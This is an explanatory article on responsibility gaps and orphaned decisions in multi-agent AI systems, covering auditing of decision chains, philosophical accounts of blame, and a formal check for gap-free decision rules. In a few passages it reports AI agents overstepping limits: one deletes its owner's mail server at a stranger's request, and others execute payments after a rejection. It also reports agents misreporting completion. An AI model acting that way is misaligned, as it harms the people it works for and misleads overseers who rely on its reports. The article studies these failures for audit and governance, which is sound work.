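# Responsibility gaps and orphaned decisions in multi-agent systems

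## Agents, delegation and the links of a decision chain

Responsibility gaps and orphaned decisions can arise when several software agents and people contribute to one action. A responsibility gap is an outcome for which no party meets the conditions for being responsible. An orphaned decision is a decision that lacks a required step or an owner for one of its steps. For example, a manager approves a payment and nobody makes it, or a program makes a payment that nobody approved. The two failures can occur together or separately.

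### Agents, principals and orchestrators

In computing, an agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines such an agent by a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software uses its tools to carry out the step, and the model receives the result and plans again. The loop matters for responsibility because the details of an action are decided only while the agent runs, so a person who tells an agent to pay the month's invoices has not chosen the individual payments.

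The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Security engineers also use the word for anything that holds credentials. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of delegation, describes the agent itself as "a principal with credentials and permissions but no independent intent". An auditor who finds a "principal" field in a log should therefore check which sense the designers meant, since the field may contain only the name of a service account.

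An orchestrator is an agent or an ordinary program that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. Such arrangements were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that organisations had many agents but seldom connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, in which an orchestrator starts worker agents on separate sub-tasks. Agents could also affect one another without anyone planning it, through a shared document, calendar or codebase. This evidence gives only a rough idea of how common these arrangements were, because it comes from conversations with selected firms and the market changes quickly.

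### Delegation, and how one action gets many contributors

Delegation means passing a task, with some authority to act, from one party to another. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish it from splitting a task into parts, because whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility. A person can delegate to an agent, an agent to another agent, and an agent to a person, as when ride-hailing software assigns trips to drivers. An orchestrator and its sub-agents form a hierarchy, but agents of equal standing can also delegate to each other.

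Delegating a task does not end a party's responsibility for it. A 2013 definition from W3C, the body that sets standards for the web, states that the party for whom a delegate acts "retains some responsibility for the outcome of the delegated work". LinkML's *Class: Delegation*, a reference page that reproduces the definition, gives the example of a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but the definition leaves open who bears the responsibility and to what degree. A record of delegation likewise shows who acted for whom, but the organisation has to settle separately who must answer for the outcome.

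Each delegation adds a contributor to an action, but an action can also have many contributors without any delegation between them. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built a simulated company in which five service roles, including support, billing and retention, deal with the same customer in turn. Each role may grant compensation up to a local limit. The total can exceed the company's cap for one customer even if every role stays within its own limit. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and hold that one can attribute such a harm only to the participating agents as a group. Better logs would not change that, because there was no single decisive step to record.

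### One supplier payment and its five links

A hypothetical company uses agents to pay its suppliers. A planning agent reads an invoice for €18,400 and proposes to pay it. A risk agent compares the amount and the bank details with the purchase order and reports no objection. A manager approves the payment. An orchestrator delegates the job to a payment agent, which sends an instruction to the bank, and the bank moves the money. A reconciliation agent then matches the bank's statement with the invoice and closes the case. Seven parties took part in one transfer, not counting the supplier or the people who configured the agents.

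The steps form a decision chain with five links: proposal, authorisation, delegation, execution and confirmed completion. Each link needs its own evidence, and in each case a hurried auditor could mistake a weaker record for that evidence.

| Link | In the example | Evidence that it took place | Record that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The planning agent asks to pay the invoice | The stored request, with its time, its sender, the amount and the payee's account | A summary of the request, written afterwards |
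| Authorisation | The manager approves | The decision itself: who made it, by what authority, for which amount and account, and until when it holds | The risk agent's "no objection" |
| Delegation | The orchestrator assigns the payment | An assignment that names both parties, the task and the permitted action, with the recipient's acceptance | The bare fact that the payment agent acted |
| Execution | The bank moves the money | The bank's own transaction record | A log entry that the payment agent contacted the bank |
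| Confirmed completion | The reconciliation agent closes the case | A match between the bank's record and the approved amount and account | The payment agent's status, "completed" |

The risk agent's check informs the manager's decision, and it counts as an authorisation only if the company has given the risk agent the power to approve. The company can also authorise payments in advance, through a standing rule that lets agents pay small invoices matching an order. The evidence of authorisation is then the rule, with its author, date and limits, and a record that the invoice fell within those limits.

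Hong (2026), in *AZOWL AgentOps*, draws similar distinctions for a working product. The system keeps separate records of the sender's permission to create work, the task's current assignment, the scope and validity of any approval, and the receipt for the effect, meaning the change in an outside system. Hong explains that a status field cannot replace the receipt because the screen may still show a task as running after the agent has reported it complete, and an outside service may have already acted on an interrupted request while the agent is waiting for a response. Hong's organisation makes the product, and the comparative tests consisted of 28 runs on synthetic data, with simulated services for the protected writes. The paper is a fair source for the distinctions, but it provides little evidence of how well the product would maintain them in daily use.

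A strong link in a decision chain does not make up for a missing one. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a theoretical paper on authorisation, recommends a register with a separate row for each step that matters, so that approval of one step is not treated as approval of those around it. For example, a manager who approves a payment has not approved a different account number that an agent substitutes later. The paper lists more than five steps, from setting the agenda and drawing up the options to appeal and revision. A chain that begins at the proposal would miss a planning agent that dropped an overdue invoice before anyone saw the list. Where such an omission could do harm, an auditor should add the earlier steps.

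Evidence of approval can also go out of date. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a withdrawn approval or a changed contact may invalidate a message already in the queue, and that a failed acknowledgement can leave delivery uncertain. The approval therefore has to be valid when the bank receives the instruction, which may be hours after the manager gave approval. Sometimes the correct finding about a link is "unknown". *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by using three possible results for checking a record against a rule: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record lacks a field needed to decide. An auditor who reports the third result as one of the other two may miss a violation or report one that did not happen.

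### The forms of orphaned decision

As a working definition, a decision is orphaned when its chain lacks a required link, or when at some step no named person or organisational role owns it. The payment can go wrong in five ways.

- Proposed and never decided: the planning agent sends its request to a manager who left the company in the spring. Nobody approves it, nobody refuses it, and the supplier waits.
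- Approved and never executed: the manager approves, the orchestrator restarts a minute later, and after the restart it no longer treats the payment as pending.
- Executed without approval: the manager refuses, but the workflow runs the same next step whichever button she presses, and the bank pays.
- Executed with no owner: the manager approves and the bank pays, but the payment agent belonged to a team that the company has since dissolved. When the supplier reports a double payment, nobody has the duty to explain what the agent did.
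- Declared complete without proof: the payment agent reports success and the reconciliation agent closes the case on the strength of that report. The bank had in fact rejected the account number.

The definition says "required" because some chains are complete without every step. A proposal that the manager refuses needs no execution, so a refusal that holds completes the chain. To apply the word "never", an auditor needs a deadline for each step, since without one an orphaned request looks the same as one that arrived this morning. The forms also leave traces in different places. Someone who starts from the bank's list of payments will miss the first two, and someone who starts from the manager's approvals will miss the third.

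At least two of the forms occur in real software. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that agents left seven of 300 approvals unfinished and that four of 59 public workflows went ahead after a rejection.

The term "orphaned decision" has no settled definition, and earlier writers have used it more narrowly. *Why Execution Still Stalls in Your Organization Even When Everyone Is 'Aligned'* (Akinola-Odusola, 2026), an opinion article on management, applies it to a choice that leaders have made and that nobody then owns. This is close to the second form, but does not concern AI. *Who Owns the Decision When AI Is Wrong?*, an undated post by the vendor MJB Technology, uses "orphan decisions" for those that AI influences or initiates and that lack a clearly defined human owner, which covers the fourth form. Neither definition covers false reports of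 completion, or actions taken without approval if somebody owns them. Both pieces are commentary and give no data on how often the problem occurs.

Two related terms describe software rather than decisions. Reid and colleagues use "orphaned instances" for sub-agents that keep running after someone has stopped their supervisor. *Control 3.6*, part of a governance guide for agents on Microsoft's platforms, covers "orphaned agents", meaning agents that have no assigned owner or whose makers have abandoned them. An orphaned agent may well produce orphaned decisions, but it may also sit idle, and an agent with an owner can still produce an orphaned decision, for example by paying an invoice that nobody approved.

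### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

Suppose the €18,400 goes to a fraudster because the planning agent copied the account number from a forged invoice. The question "who is responsible?" then has at least four meanings.

Causal responsibility concerns what brought about the outcome. The forger, the planning agent, the risk agent that raised no objection, the manager and the bank all contributed. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on things such as what a person knew and whether they could have acted otherwise. A manager who ignored a warning about forged invoices is more open to blame than one who had no reason to doubt this invoice. Accountability is the duty of an identified party to explain the decision and bear consequences for it. The head of accounts may have that duty without having handled the payment or done anything wrong. Legal liability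 is what the law or a contract imposes, such as compensation or a penalty. The company may still owe the supplier its money, whoever was at fault.

The answers can point to different parties even when the facts are clear. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone other than the owner asked it to. The cause is easy to find, but the paper leaves open whether the owner, the person who made the request or the organisation that deployed the agent should be responsible. Reid and colleagues treat finding the agent that caused an outcome and finding the principal who authorised it as two tasks, either of which can fail while the other succeeds. If several people share an account, for instance, a log may identify the agent but not the person it acted for.

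Accountability also needs evidence. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) treats accountability as a relation among designers, operators, auditors, regulators and the people affected, which holds only while they share records from which they can reconstruct the decision. Without such records, a company can name an owner for every payment, but those owners may be unable to explain any of them.

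### Why a gap is not the same as an orphaned decision

A responsibility gap and an orphaned decision can each exist without the other. The gap concerns an outcome and the parties to it, while the orphaned decision concerns the decision chain that led, or failed to lead, to an outcome.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes a gap in which no link is obviously missing. A reviewer approves a software change because the automated tests passed, and those tests depend on the agents' own reports that they had finished. Every component works as its designers intended, yet no party has both the authority to decide and the capacity to understand what it is deciding. The same could happen with the supplier payment. The manager approves it because the risk agent raised no objection, the risk agent relied on the planning agent's reading of the invoice, and all five links are on file. Whether this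 is a gap depends on the conditions set for responsibility. The manager is responsible if a signature is enough, but perhaps nobody is if responsibility requires understanding. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, use another common condition, that the party could have prevented the outcome. Under that condition, two factories can together kill a fish while neither is individually responsible.

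In the reverse case, a decision is orphaned but leaves no responsibility gap. For example, an engineer who wants faster payments deliberately removes the approval step, and the payment agent pays an invoice that no one authorised. The decision is orphaned because its chain lacks a required link, but on most accounts of responsibility there is no gap, because the engineer knew what the change would do and could have left the step in place.

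Responsibility diffusion is the opposite of a gap because several parties are responsible for one outcome, and each may leave it to the others. Writers do not use this term consistently either. Solozobov applies it to cases where nobody can attribute accountability to identifiable people or roles, which is much closer to a gap. The difference affects the remedy, since a company has to choose one owner if a payment has three, and appoint one if it has none.

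To look for orphaned decisions, an auditor needs the records, a list of the required links and owners, and a deadline for each step. Before looking for responsibility gaps, the auditor must choose which conditions make a party responsible. Two auditors who choose different conditions can reach opposite findings from the same records.

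## Choosing which kind of responsibility gap to test for

Writers use "responsibility gap" for several different faults, and a system can have one without another. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), a survey of the philosophical literature, offers a definition that covers many of these uses. On this definition, a gap exists when people firmly think somebody should bear more responsibility for an outcome than leading theories assign. A gap can therefore exist even if some people bear part of the responsibility. A storm that destroys a house leaves no gap, because nobody can reasonably expect a culprit.

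The supplier payment shows that a case can have a responsibility gap in one sense but not in another. A forged invoice with a new account number again sends the €18,400 to a fraudster, but this time the risk agent stores earlier cases and adjusts its checks to them. Managers have approved hundreds of genuine account changes, so the agent now treats a change as routine and raises no objection. The manager approves the payment, the bank pays, and all five links of the decision chain are on file.

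The auditor should first specify which outcome is under examination. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) explain how each part of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" can vary. If the auditor asks who is responsible for the loss, the forger is a true answer whatever the company did, but one of little use to the company. It is more useful to ask who is responsible for the company's system accepting an account that did not belong to the supplier. Porter and colleagues also warn against stopping at the person with the nearest causal connection. Someone who supervises a machine can be blamed for failures they had little control over or knowledge of, and this could easily happen to the manager who approved this payment.

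### Machines that nobody can predict or control

Matthias (2004) brought the term into the debate on AI in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the common view that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. For an ordinary machine, the operating manual helps to settle who meets these conditions. It lists what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the result and is responsible for it. For example, if someone burns down a house while using a candle normally, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

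This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning in use, because its behaviour comes to depend on what it encounters after it leaves the factory. One of Matthias's examples is a Mars vehicle that stores video images of terrain with an estimate of how easy each stretch was to cross. Suppose it drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle chose its route from facts gathered on Mars. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face cases in which nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible.

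To find a gap of this kind, an auditor has to show that everyone who might have been responsible, including the developer, the staff who configured the agent and the manager, lacked the necessary knowledge or control. The evidence consists of the risk agent's stored memory at the time of the payment, the results of tests before use, the vendor's warnings, and a record of who could have stopped or corrected the agent. The risk agent resembles the Mars vehicle because it has a memory of past approvals, but a single document could disprove the gap. If a tester reported in March that the agent was growing lenient about changed accounts, somebody could have predicted the error. Matthias allows for such a finding, noting that the maker of a learning lift might still be responsible for selling it without proper warning of its dangers.

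His argument also depends on human supervision being impossible or too expensive. He discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist, and a controller that runs sixteen lifts in real time. But a payment of €18,400 can wait while someone telephones the supplier. If the company skipped that call, the auditor should find out who decided to skip it before reporting that nobody had control.

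### Many hands

An older problem, which Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, arises without any learning machine. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) quotes his 1980 description of government, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible". Some people may well be responsible, but nobody can identify which ones.

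AI increases the number of contributors. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes an automated car whose behaviour depends on its driver, the manufacturer, two software companies, data from other drivers, a standards agency, a traffic regulator and a licensing agency. The supplier payment is similar once the auditor counts the vendors and the staff who configured the agents, as well as the seven parties in the transfer.

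To separate two situations that look alike from outside, the auditor needs a list of contributors that states what each one did, knew and could have changed. The list may show that one engineer knowingly switched off the alert for changed accounts. In that case, someone was responsible all along and the company could not find her. Or the list may be complete and contain only small, excusable contributions. The payment then has a gap in Da Silva's sense only if those contributions add up to less responsibility than the outcome seems to call for. The number of contributors does not prove such a shortfall. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call it "too quick" to conclude from joint action that individual responsibility falls short in principle.

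### Votes that leave nobody responsible

A gap can also come from the rule for combining people's judgements, even with perfect records and only three people. Suppose the company replaces the manager with three reviewers, who each judge whether the invoice is genuine, whether the amount is right and whether the goods have arrived. The company pays if each question gets a majority of yes votes. Anna doubts the invoice, Ben the amount and Carla the delivery, and each is satisfied on the other two points. Every question gets two yes votes, so the company pays, although each reviewer alone would have refused. Duijf and Van De Putte describe the same pattern in a committee deciding whether to interview a job candidate.

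Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use the term "responsibility void" for an outcome of several people's actions for which none of them is responsible. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

- Agency: the person can act intentionally, plan, and tell right from wrong.
- Causal relevance: the person's conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome.
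- Avoidance: the person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

The dispute over the three reviewers is about avoidance. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that nobody is responsible in such cases. Braham and van Hees disagreed in a 2011 paper. As Duijf and Van De Putte summarise their argument, each reviewer could have answered no to all three questions, which was the best available way to prevent the payment. All three are therefore responsible, provided that an untruthful answer is an acceptable option. It may be acceptable in a committee whose members vote tactically, but it is not in an accounts department whose rules oblige reviewers to record what they found, so the responsibility void remains there.

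Under Jiang and Naumov's stricter condition, a party must have been able to prevent the outcome whatever the others did. If the reviewers answer at the same time, none of them could have done that. So the same three votes leave a void under this condition, even if reviewers may lie, but not under the 2011 argument.

The auditor needs the voting rule, the individual answers and the company's instructions on how reviewers must answer. Formal methods can also check a whole rule for voids before anybody uses it. Porter and colleagues follow most of the literature in denying that AI systems are moral agents. On their view, if the reviewers are software agents, all three fail the agency condition. The auditor then has to examine the people who chose the rule and installed the agents.

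### Four gaps with different causes

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Matthias dealt with only one form of responsibility, blame, and only one cause of gaps, machine learning. They hold that gaps can also arise in systems that don't learn, and they distinguish four kinds of gap.

A culpability gap exists when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, because nobody could reasonably have predicted or avoided it. Matthias's learning machines are one source of such gaps, and a complex organisation can produce them without any AI. In the supplier payment, the evidence is again what each person knew and could control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give practical reasons to care about these gaps. People who can regularly avoid blame have less incentive to prevent harm, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and people who want someone to blame may choose a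 scapegoat.

A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their reasons and actions to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example is a doctor who uses diagnostic software and cannot give the patient the reasons for the diagnosis. If the supplier asks the manager why she approved the new account and she answers, "The risk agent raised no objection," she describes what happened but gives no reason to believe that the account was the supplier's. The auditor can test for this gap by interviewing the manager and the engineers and comparing their explanations with the stored inputs. The related fault, in which someone with the authority to approve a decision lacks the capacity to understand it, needs its own tests.

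A public accountability gap concerns public bodies, which have a duty to explain their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them. The gap can arise when an agency buys software from a private firm that will not disclose how the software works, or when discretion moves from the official who handles a case to programmers and data analysts whom the public never sees. A private company that uses agents to pay a supplier normally has no such duty, but a city council that runs the same agents does. The software could therefore pass the test at the company and fail it at the council. Testers can check the disclosure terms in the vendor's contract and, better, the council's answer to a real request from its auditors or elected members.

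An active responsibility gap concerns the duty to prevent harm. It has two forms. People may be unaware of the duty, as when finance thinks the technical staff watch for changed accounts and the technical staff think the vendor does. Or they may know their duty but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it, as when a manager has twenty seconds for each approval and a bonus for speed. An auditor can look for this gap in job descriptions, training records, time limits and interviews before any money is lost.

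A payment can leave no culpability gap and still leave a gap in moral accountability. If the head of accounts ignored the tester's warning in March, somebody is to blame, but the manager still cannot explain her approval. Conversely, a specialist may reconstruct every step afterwards, so the company can explain the payment fully even though nobody could have foreseen it. For this reason, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainable AI is not enough to close the gaps. They add that it is not always necessary either, because a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be to blame for the deaths that follow, however opaque the system is.

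Da Silva doubts that all four gaps belong under one name, since their causes differ and a remedy for one may not fix another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had already argued that the gaps are connected and that work on one often requires attention to the others. The auditor should report a separate finding for each gap tested, and can do so without settling the naming dispute.

### The dispute over whether gaps exist

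Some philosophers think a search for gaps in blame will rarely find a real one. Königs (2022) calls such gaps a "philosophical mirage". According to *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, which examines his argument, he recognises a gap only if nobody is responsible, the machine's autonomy is the reason, and the harm did not come from carelessness or malice. Most supposed cases fail the last condition because a developer or user was careless or malicious.

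The same paper responds with a variant of Matthias's cancer software example. Several people build parts of the tool in a shared workshop for start-ups. Each falls a little short of what is required, their combined faults do not account for all the harm, and they do not form an organisation that could be responsible instead. The example makes it plausible that gaps can occur, but it does not show that they are common. An auditor can still use Königs's condition to order the work, by looking for a careless person before reporting that there is none. In the supplier payment case, that means looking for the March warning and whoever received it.

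Himmelreich's conditions for a gap, which Da Silva reports, provide another useful test. A gap requires that something with minimal agency acted, that nobody is responsible for the act, and that a human who had done the same would have been responsible. The auditor can therefore imagine a clerk in place of the risk agent. If a clerk had accepted the new account number without a telephone call, colleagues would have held the clerk responsible. If the forgery would have deceived any careful clerk, the company is the victim of a crime and has no gap under these conditions.

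Tigard (2021), whose argument Da Silva also reports, points out that responsibility includes answering for one's reasons as well as being open to blame. Some apparent gaps in blame therefore disappear once somebody gives a proper explanation. Da Silva replies that it is not obvious that an explanation can fill a gap in blame when the victim needs redress. A supplier that has waited two months for payment may be glad to learn how the risk agent went wrong by relying on its memory, but will still want redress.

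Other writers accept that gaps exist but deny that they always matter. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. Simpson and Müller (2016), as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci present them, think that society can accept such failures from AI too, if designers keep them as rare as is technically feasible and minimise the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this presupposes a standard of reasonable care for AI, which is what is in dispute, and risks leaving engineers to set that standard. The objection is weaker for routine payments than for weapons or cars. If a company's clerks always telephoned suppliers about changed accounts, the company can hold its agents to the same standard.

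Danaher (2022) argues that a responsibility gap can be desirable. When every option harms someone, letting a machine choose may spare people a burden they would bear badly. Paying an invoice is not such a choice, so his argument does not excuse a gap here.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) focus on control rather than blame, and write about control gaps. For the supplier payment, an auditor would ask whether the company retained enough control over the risk agent to keep the danger of misdirected payments acceptably low. The auditor can check this before any loss occurs and without deciding who would deserve blame.

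### Holding the company itself responsible

Pettit's answer to responsibility voids is to hold the group responsible. Da Silva recounts one of Pettit's cases, a ferry that sank in the English Channel on 6 March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company's checking and management routines extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault. If the company is an agent in its own right, it can bear the responsibility that its members do not. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a similar arrangement, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* summarizes as fault that belongs to the group itself and does not divide among its members.

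List (2021) applies the idea to AI. According to Da Silva, List would hold an AI system responsible in the way a company is, if the system meets the conditions for responsibility. If it does not, somebody else should accept strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for the harm it causes, which List regards as second best. Whether the law imposes such liability is a separate question from whether a moral gap exists.

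The group answer has three difficulties. Porter and colleagues accept that institutions are moral agents only in a weak sense, in which an institution's agency reduces to that of its members. On that view, it is hard to see how a company could have a responsibility that none of its members has. The answer also requires a group organised enough to act. The company that runs all the agents in the supplier payment qualifies, but three vendors whose agents happened to interact may not. Finally, Jiang and Naumov warn that group responsibility can produce a "circle of blame", in which members pass responsibility to one another. For the supplier payment, the company is a sensible party to pay and apologise, but naming it does not identify which check its staff should change.

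Naming a senior person has a similar limit. Da Silva reports a dilemma from Kiener (2022) about chief executives and commanders who accept responsibility because of their role. If they are blameworthy, there was no gap, and if they are not, accepting responsibility does not make them blameworthy. Kiener proposes instead that a suitable person can take responsibility after the event and accept the consequences that a fully responsible party would have faced. He builds on the work of Enoch, who holds that one cannot choose to accept blame. The head of accounts can therefore meet her duty as owner by explaining the payment and bearing its consequences, but the auditor should not treat that as proof that somebody was culpable.

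### From the choice of meaning to a remedy

The choice depends on what the finding is for. A disciplinary hearing needs a finding about culpability, while a council's elected members need one about public accountability. A review before launch can test for gaps in the voting rule and in active responsibility, since neither test requires a loss to have happened. An auditor who hasn't been told what the finding is for should test for several kinds of gap and state the conditions used for each.

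Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing systems to meet a condition called tracing, which is part of a wider approach, meaningful human control. For every relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use must know enough about what it can and cannot do. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for it, and be able to fulfil the role. For the risk agent, the auditor asks who this person is, then checks that they knew about the agent's memory and had the power to reset it. A second condition, tracking, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons, such as the company's wish to pay only its real suppliers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci present the approach as a proposal that future work has to develop and substantiate, so a system that meets both conditions may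 still have responsibility gaps.

A gap does not always call for a remedy in which somebody accepts responsibility. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* proposes that somebody should do so if six conditions hold:

- The situation threatens more than trivial harm.
- The gap is unavoidable, or there are reasons to let it arise.
- Somebody can address the harm.
- Addressing it would serve a purpose of responsibility, such as compensation or apology.
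- There are reasons to call on a particular person.
- Nothing else would serve the purpose.

If insurance repays the €18,400, for example, compensation doesn't require anyone to take responsibility, but the supplier may still be owed an apology.

The remedies below apply these arguments to the payment system. They follow from the definitions, but the philosophical works behind them do not measure how effective such remedies are.

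| Meaning | Question asked | Evidence needed | Remedy if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable learning machine (Matthias) | Could anyone have predicted or controlled what the agent learned to do? | The agent's memory at the time, test results, vendor warnings, a record of who could intervene | Stop the agent from learning in use, or restore a human check on changed accounts |
| Many hands (Thompson) | Can anyone identify the responsible people among all the contributors? | A complete list of contributors, with what each did, knew and could have changed | Keep the list up to date and name one owner for each step |
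| Responsibility void (Braham and van Hees) | Did at least one person meet the conditions of agency, causal relevance and avoidance? | The voting rule, the individual answers, the instructions to reviewers | Add a direct vote on the payment, or give one person the final decision |
| Culpability gap (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci) | Does everyone involved have a legitimate excuse? | What each person knew, intended and could control, and the expected standard of care | Set a standard of care, and give a named person the knowledge and power to meet it |
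| Moral accountability gap (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci) | Can the people involved explain their reasons to those affected? | Interviews, compared with the stored inputs and outputs | Train the approvers and show them the reasons behind each recommendation |
| Public accountability gap (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci) | Can the public body explain the decision to a forum that may judge it? | Disclosure terms in contracts, the answer to a real request | Require disclosure from vendors and appoint an official who can answer |
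| Active responsibility gap (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci) | Do people know their duty to prevent harm, and can they fulfil it? | Job descriptions, training records, time limits, incentives, interviews | Assign the duty in writing, with the time, training and authority that it requires |

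## Checking whether a decision rule leaves any outcome without a responsible agent

An auditor can find some responsibility gaps before a system makes its first payment, because they come from the rule that combines the parties' choices into an outcome. The test uses Jiang and Naumov's strict condition, under which a party is responsible only if it could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. The condition comes from a principle, discussed by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in 1969, that a person is responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Computer scientists call it counterfactual responsibility. Their papers call every participant in a decision an "agent", but here "party" covers people, organisations and software, and "agent" still means software.

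### The definitions and the steps of the check

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) represents a decision as a tree. The tree starts at one point and branches wherever somebody acts, and the parties' combined actions determine which point comes next. Every path ends in a leaf with the outcome Yes or No.

- Power to force an outcome: the set *win*(a, Yes) contains the points from which party a can make sure that the outcome is Yes. Every Yes leaf belongs to it. A decision point belongs to it if a has an action there that leads to a point in the set whatever the others do. The set *win*(a, No) has the same definition with No in place of Yes.
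- Responsibility: party a is responsible at a Yes leaf if some decision point on the path to it belongs to *win*(a, No). At a No leaf, the point must belong to *win*(a, Yes).
- Gap: the responsibility gap is the set of leaves at which nobody is responsible. A rule is gap-free if that set is empty.

For a rule in which the parties act in turn, an auditor can apply the definitions as follows.

1. State which outcome would be wrong. A payment is wrong if the invoice is forged, and a refusal is wrong if the invoice is genuine, so a payment rule needs two runs of the check.
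2. Draw the tree, with every option that each party has at each point, including the option of letting a deadline pass.
3. Choose one party and mark every leaf that avoids the wrong outcome. Then work back towards the start. At this party's own turn, mark the point if at least one option leads to a marked point. At anyone else's turn, mark it only if every option does.
4. Repeat the marking for each of the other parties.
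5. Follow the path to each wrong outcome and list the parties with a mark at any decision point along it. An empty list means that the path belongs to the gap. Two or more names mean that responsibility is diffuse.

A computer can run this check quickly once the tree exists. Shi (2023) showed in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* that, for a given question about responsibility, the time needed grows in proportion to the number of points in the tree.

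### Two approving agents that act in turn

Suppose the company that pays the €18,400 invoice replaces its manager with two approving agents, A and B. A decides first, and B knows what A decided. The company can let either approval release the payment, or it can require both.

| Rule | Choices | Result | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either approval is enough | A approves | Payment | Nobody |
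| Either approval is enough | A refuses, B approves | Payment | B |
| Either approval is enough | A refuses, B refuses | No payment | A and B |
| Both must approve | A refuses | No payment | Nobody |
| Both must approve | A approves, B refuses | No payment | B |
| Both must approve | A approves, B approves | Payment | A and B |

Under the first rule, if A approves a forged invoice, the payment goes through and B has no say. A could have refused, but B might then have approved, so A had no strategy that ruled out the payment. B had none either, so neither agent is responsible and the payment falls in a responsibility gap. If A refuses the forged invoice and B approves it, B is responsible, because B could have stopped the payment by refusing too. If the invoice is genuine and both refuse it, both are responsible for the failure to pay, because either could have released the payment alone.

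The second rule reverses the pattern. When both approve a forged invoice, both are responsible, because either could have blocked it by refusing. But if A refuses a genuine invoice, nobody is responsible. A could have approved, but B might still have refused, and B never got to decide. If A approves and B refuses, B alone is responsible.

Both patterns occur in the literature. In Jiang and Naumov's factory example, each factory holds 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. If the first factory dumps, neither factory is responsible, as when A approves under the first rule. Shi's example of the second rule is executive clemency in Montana, where a board had to recommend a prisoner's release before the governor could grant it. If the board refused, neither the board nor the governor had a strategy that guaranteed release.

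Letting the agents decide at the same time would widen both gaps. Nobody would be responsible for any wrongful payment under the first rule, or for any wrongful refusal under the second. The company still has to choose which gap it can tolerate. It will usually prefer to require both approvals, because a supplier can resubmit an invoice more easily than the company can recover stolen money. But if the request is to shut down an overheating machine, a wrongful refusal may be more dangerous than a wrongful approval.

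Under the first form of responsibility, A can approve a forged invoice and not be responsible for the payment, which may seem absurd. Shi addresses this with a second form. A party is responsible for "seeing to" an outcome if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and removed the last chance of a different result. A meets all three conditions when it approves under the first rule or refuses under the second. Shi proves that when only two parties act in turn, every outcome that was not inevitable has a party responsible for it in at least one of the two forms.

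A and B are both software, so finding either of them responsible does not identify a person. Jiang and Naumov (2025) suggest in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

### Why closing every gap requires a dictator

Naumov and Tao call a party a dictator at a point if it can force either outcome from there. A rule is an elected dictatorship if every path from the start to a leaf passes through a point with a dictator. Different paths can have different dictators. Their main theorem is that, if everyone can see all earlier moves, a rule is gap-free exactly when it is an elected dictatorship.

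If every path has a dictator, the rule is gap-free, because a dictator could have forced the opposite result and so is responsible for whichever result occurred. Conversely, suppose a gap-free rule has a path with no dictator, and that Anna can force payment at the earliest point on that path where anybody can force a result. She cannot also force refusal there, or she would be a dictator. The decision can then continue to a payment through steps at which Anna can always force payment and never force refusal. Nobody else can force refusal at those steps either, since Anna can force payment. But because the rule is gap-free, somebody is responsible for this payment and must have been able to force refusal before the point where Anna could first force payment. This is a contradiction, because nobody could force any result before that point. The same argument works if Anna can force refusal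 instead of payment.

The theorem explains the two-approver results. Whenever B gets to decide, B is a dictator and someone is responsible. When A settles the matter alone, the path contains no dictator.

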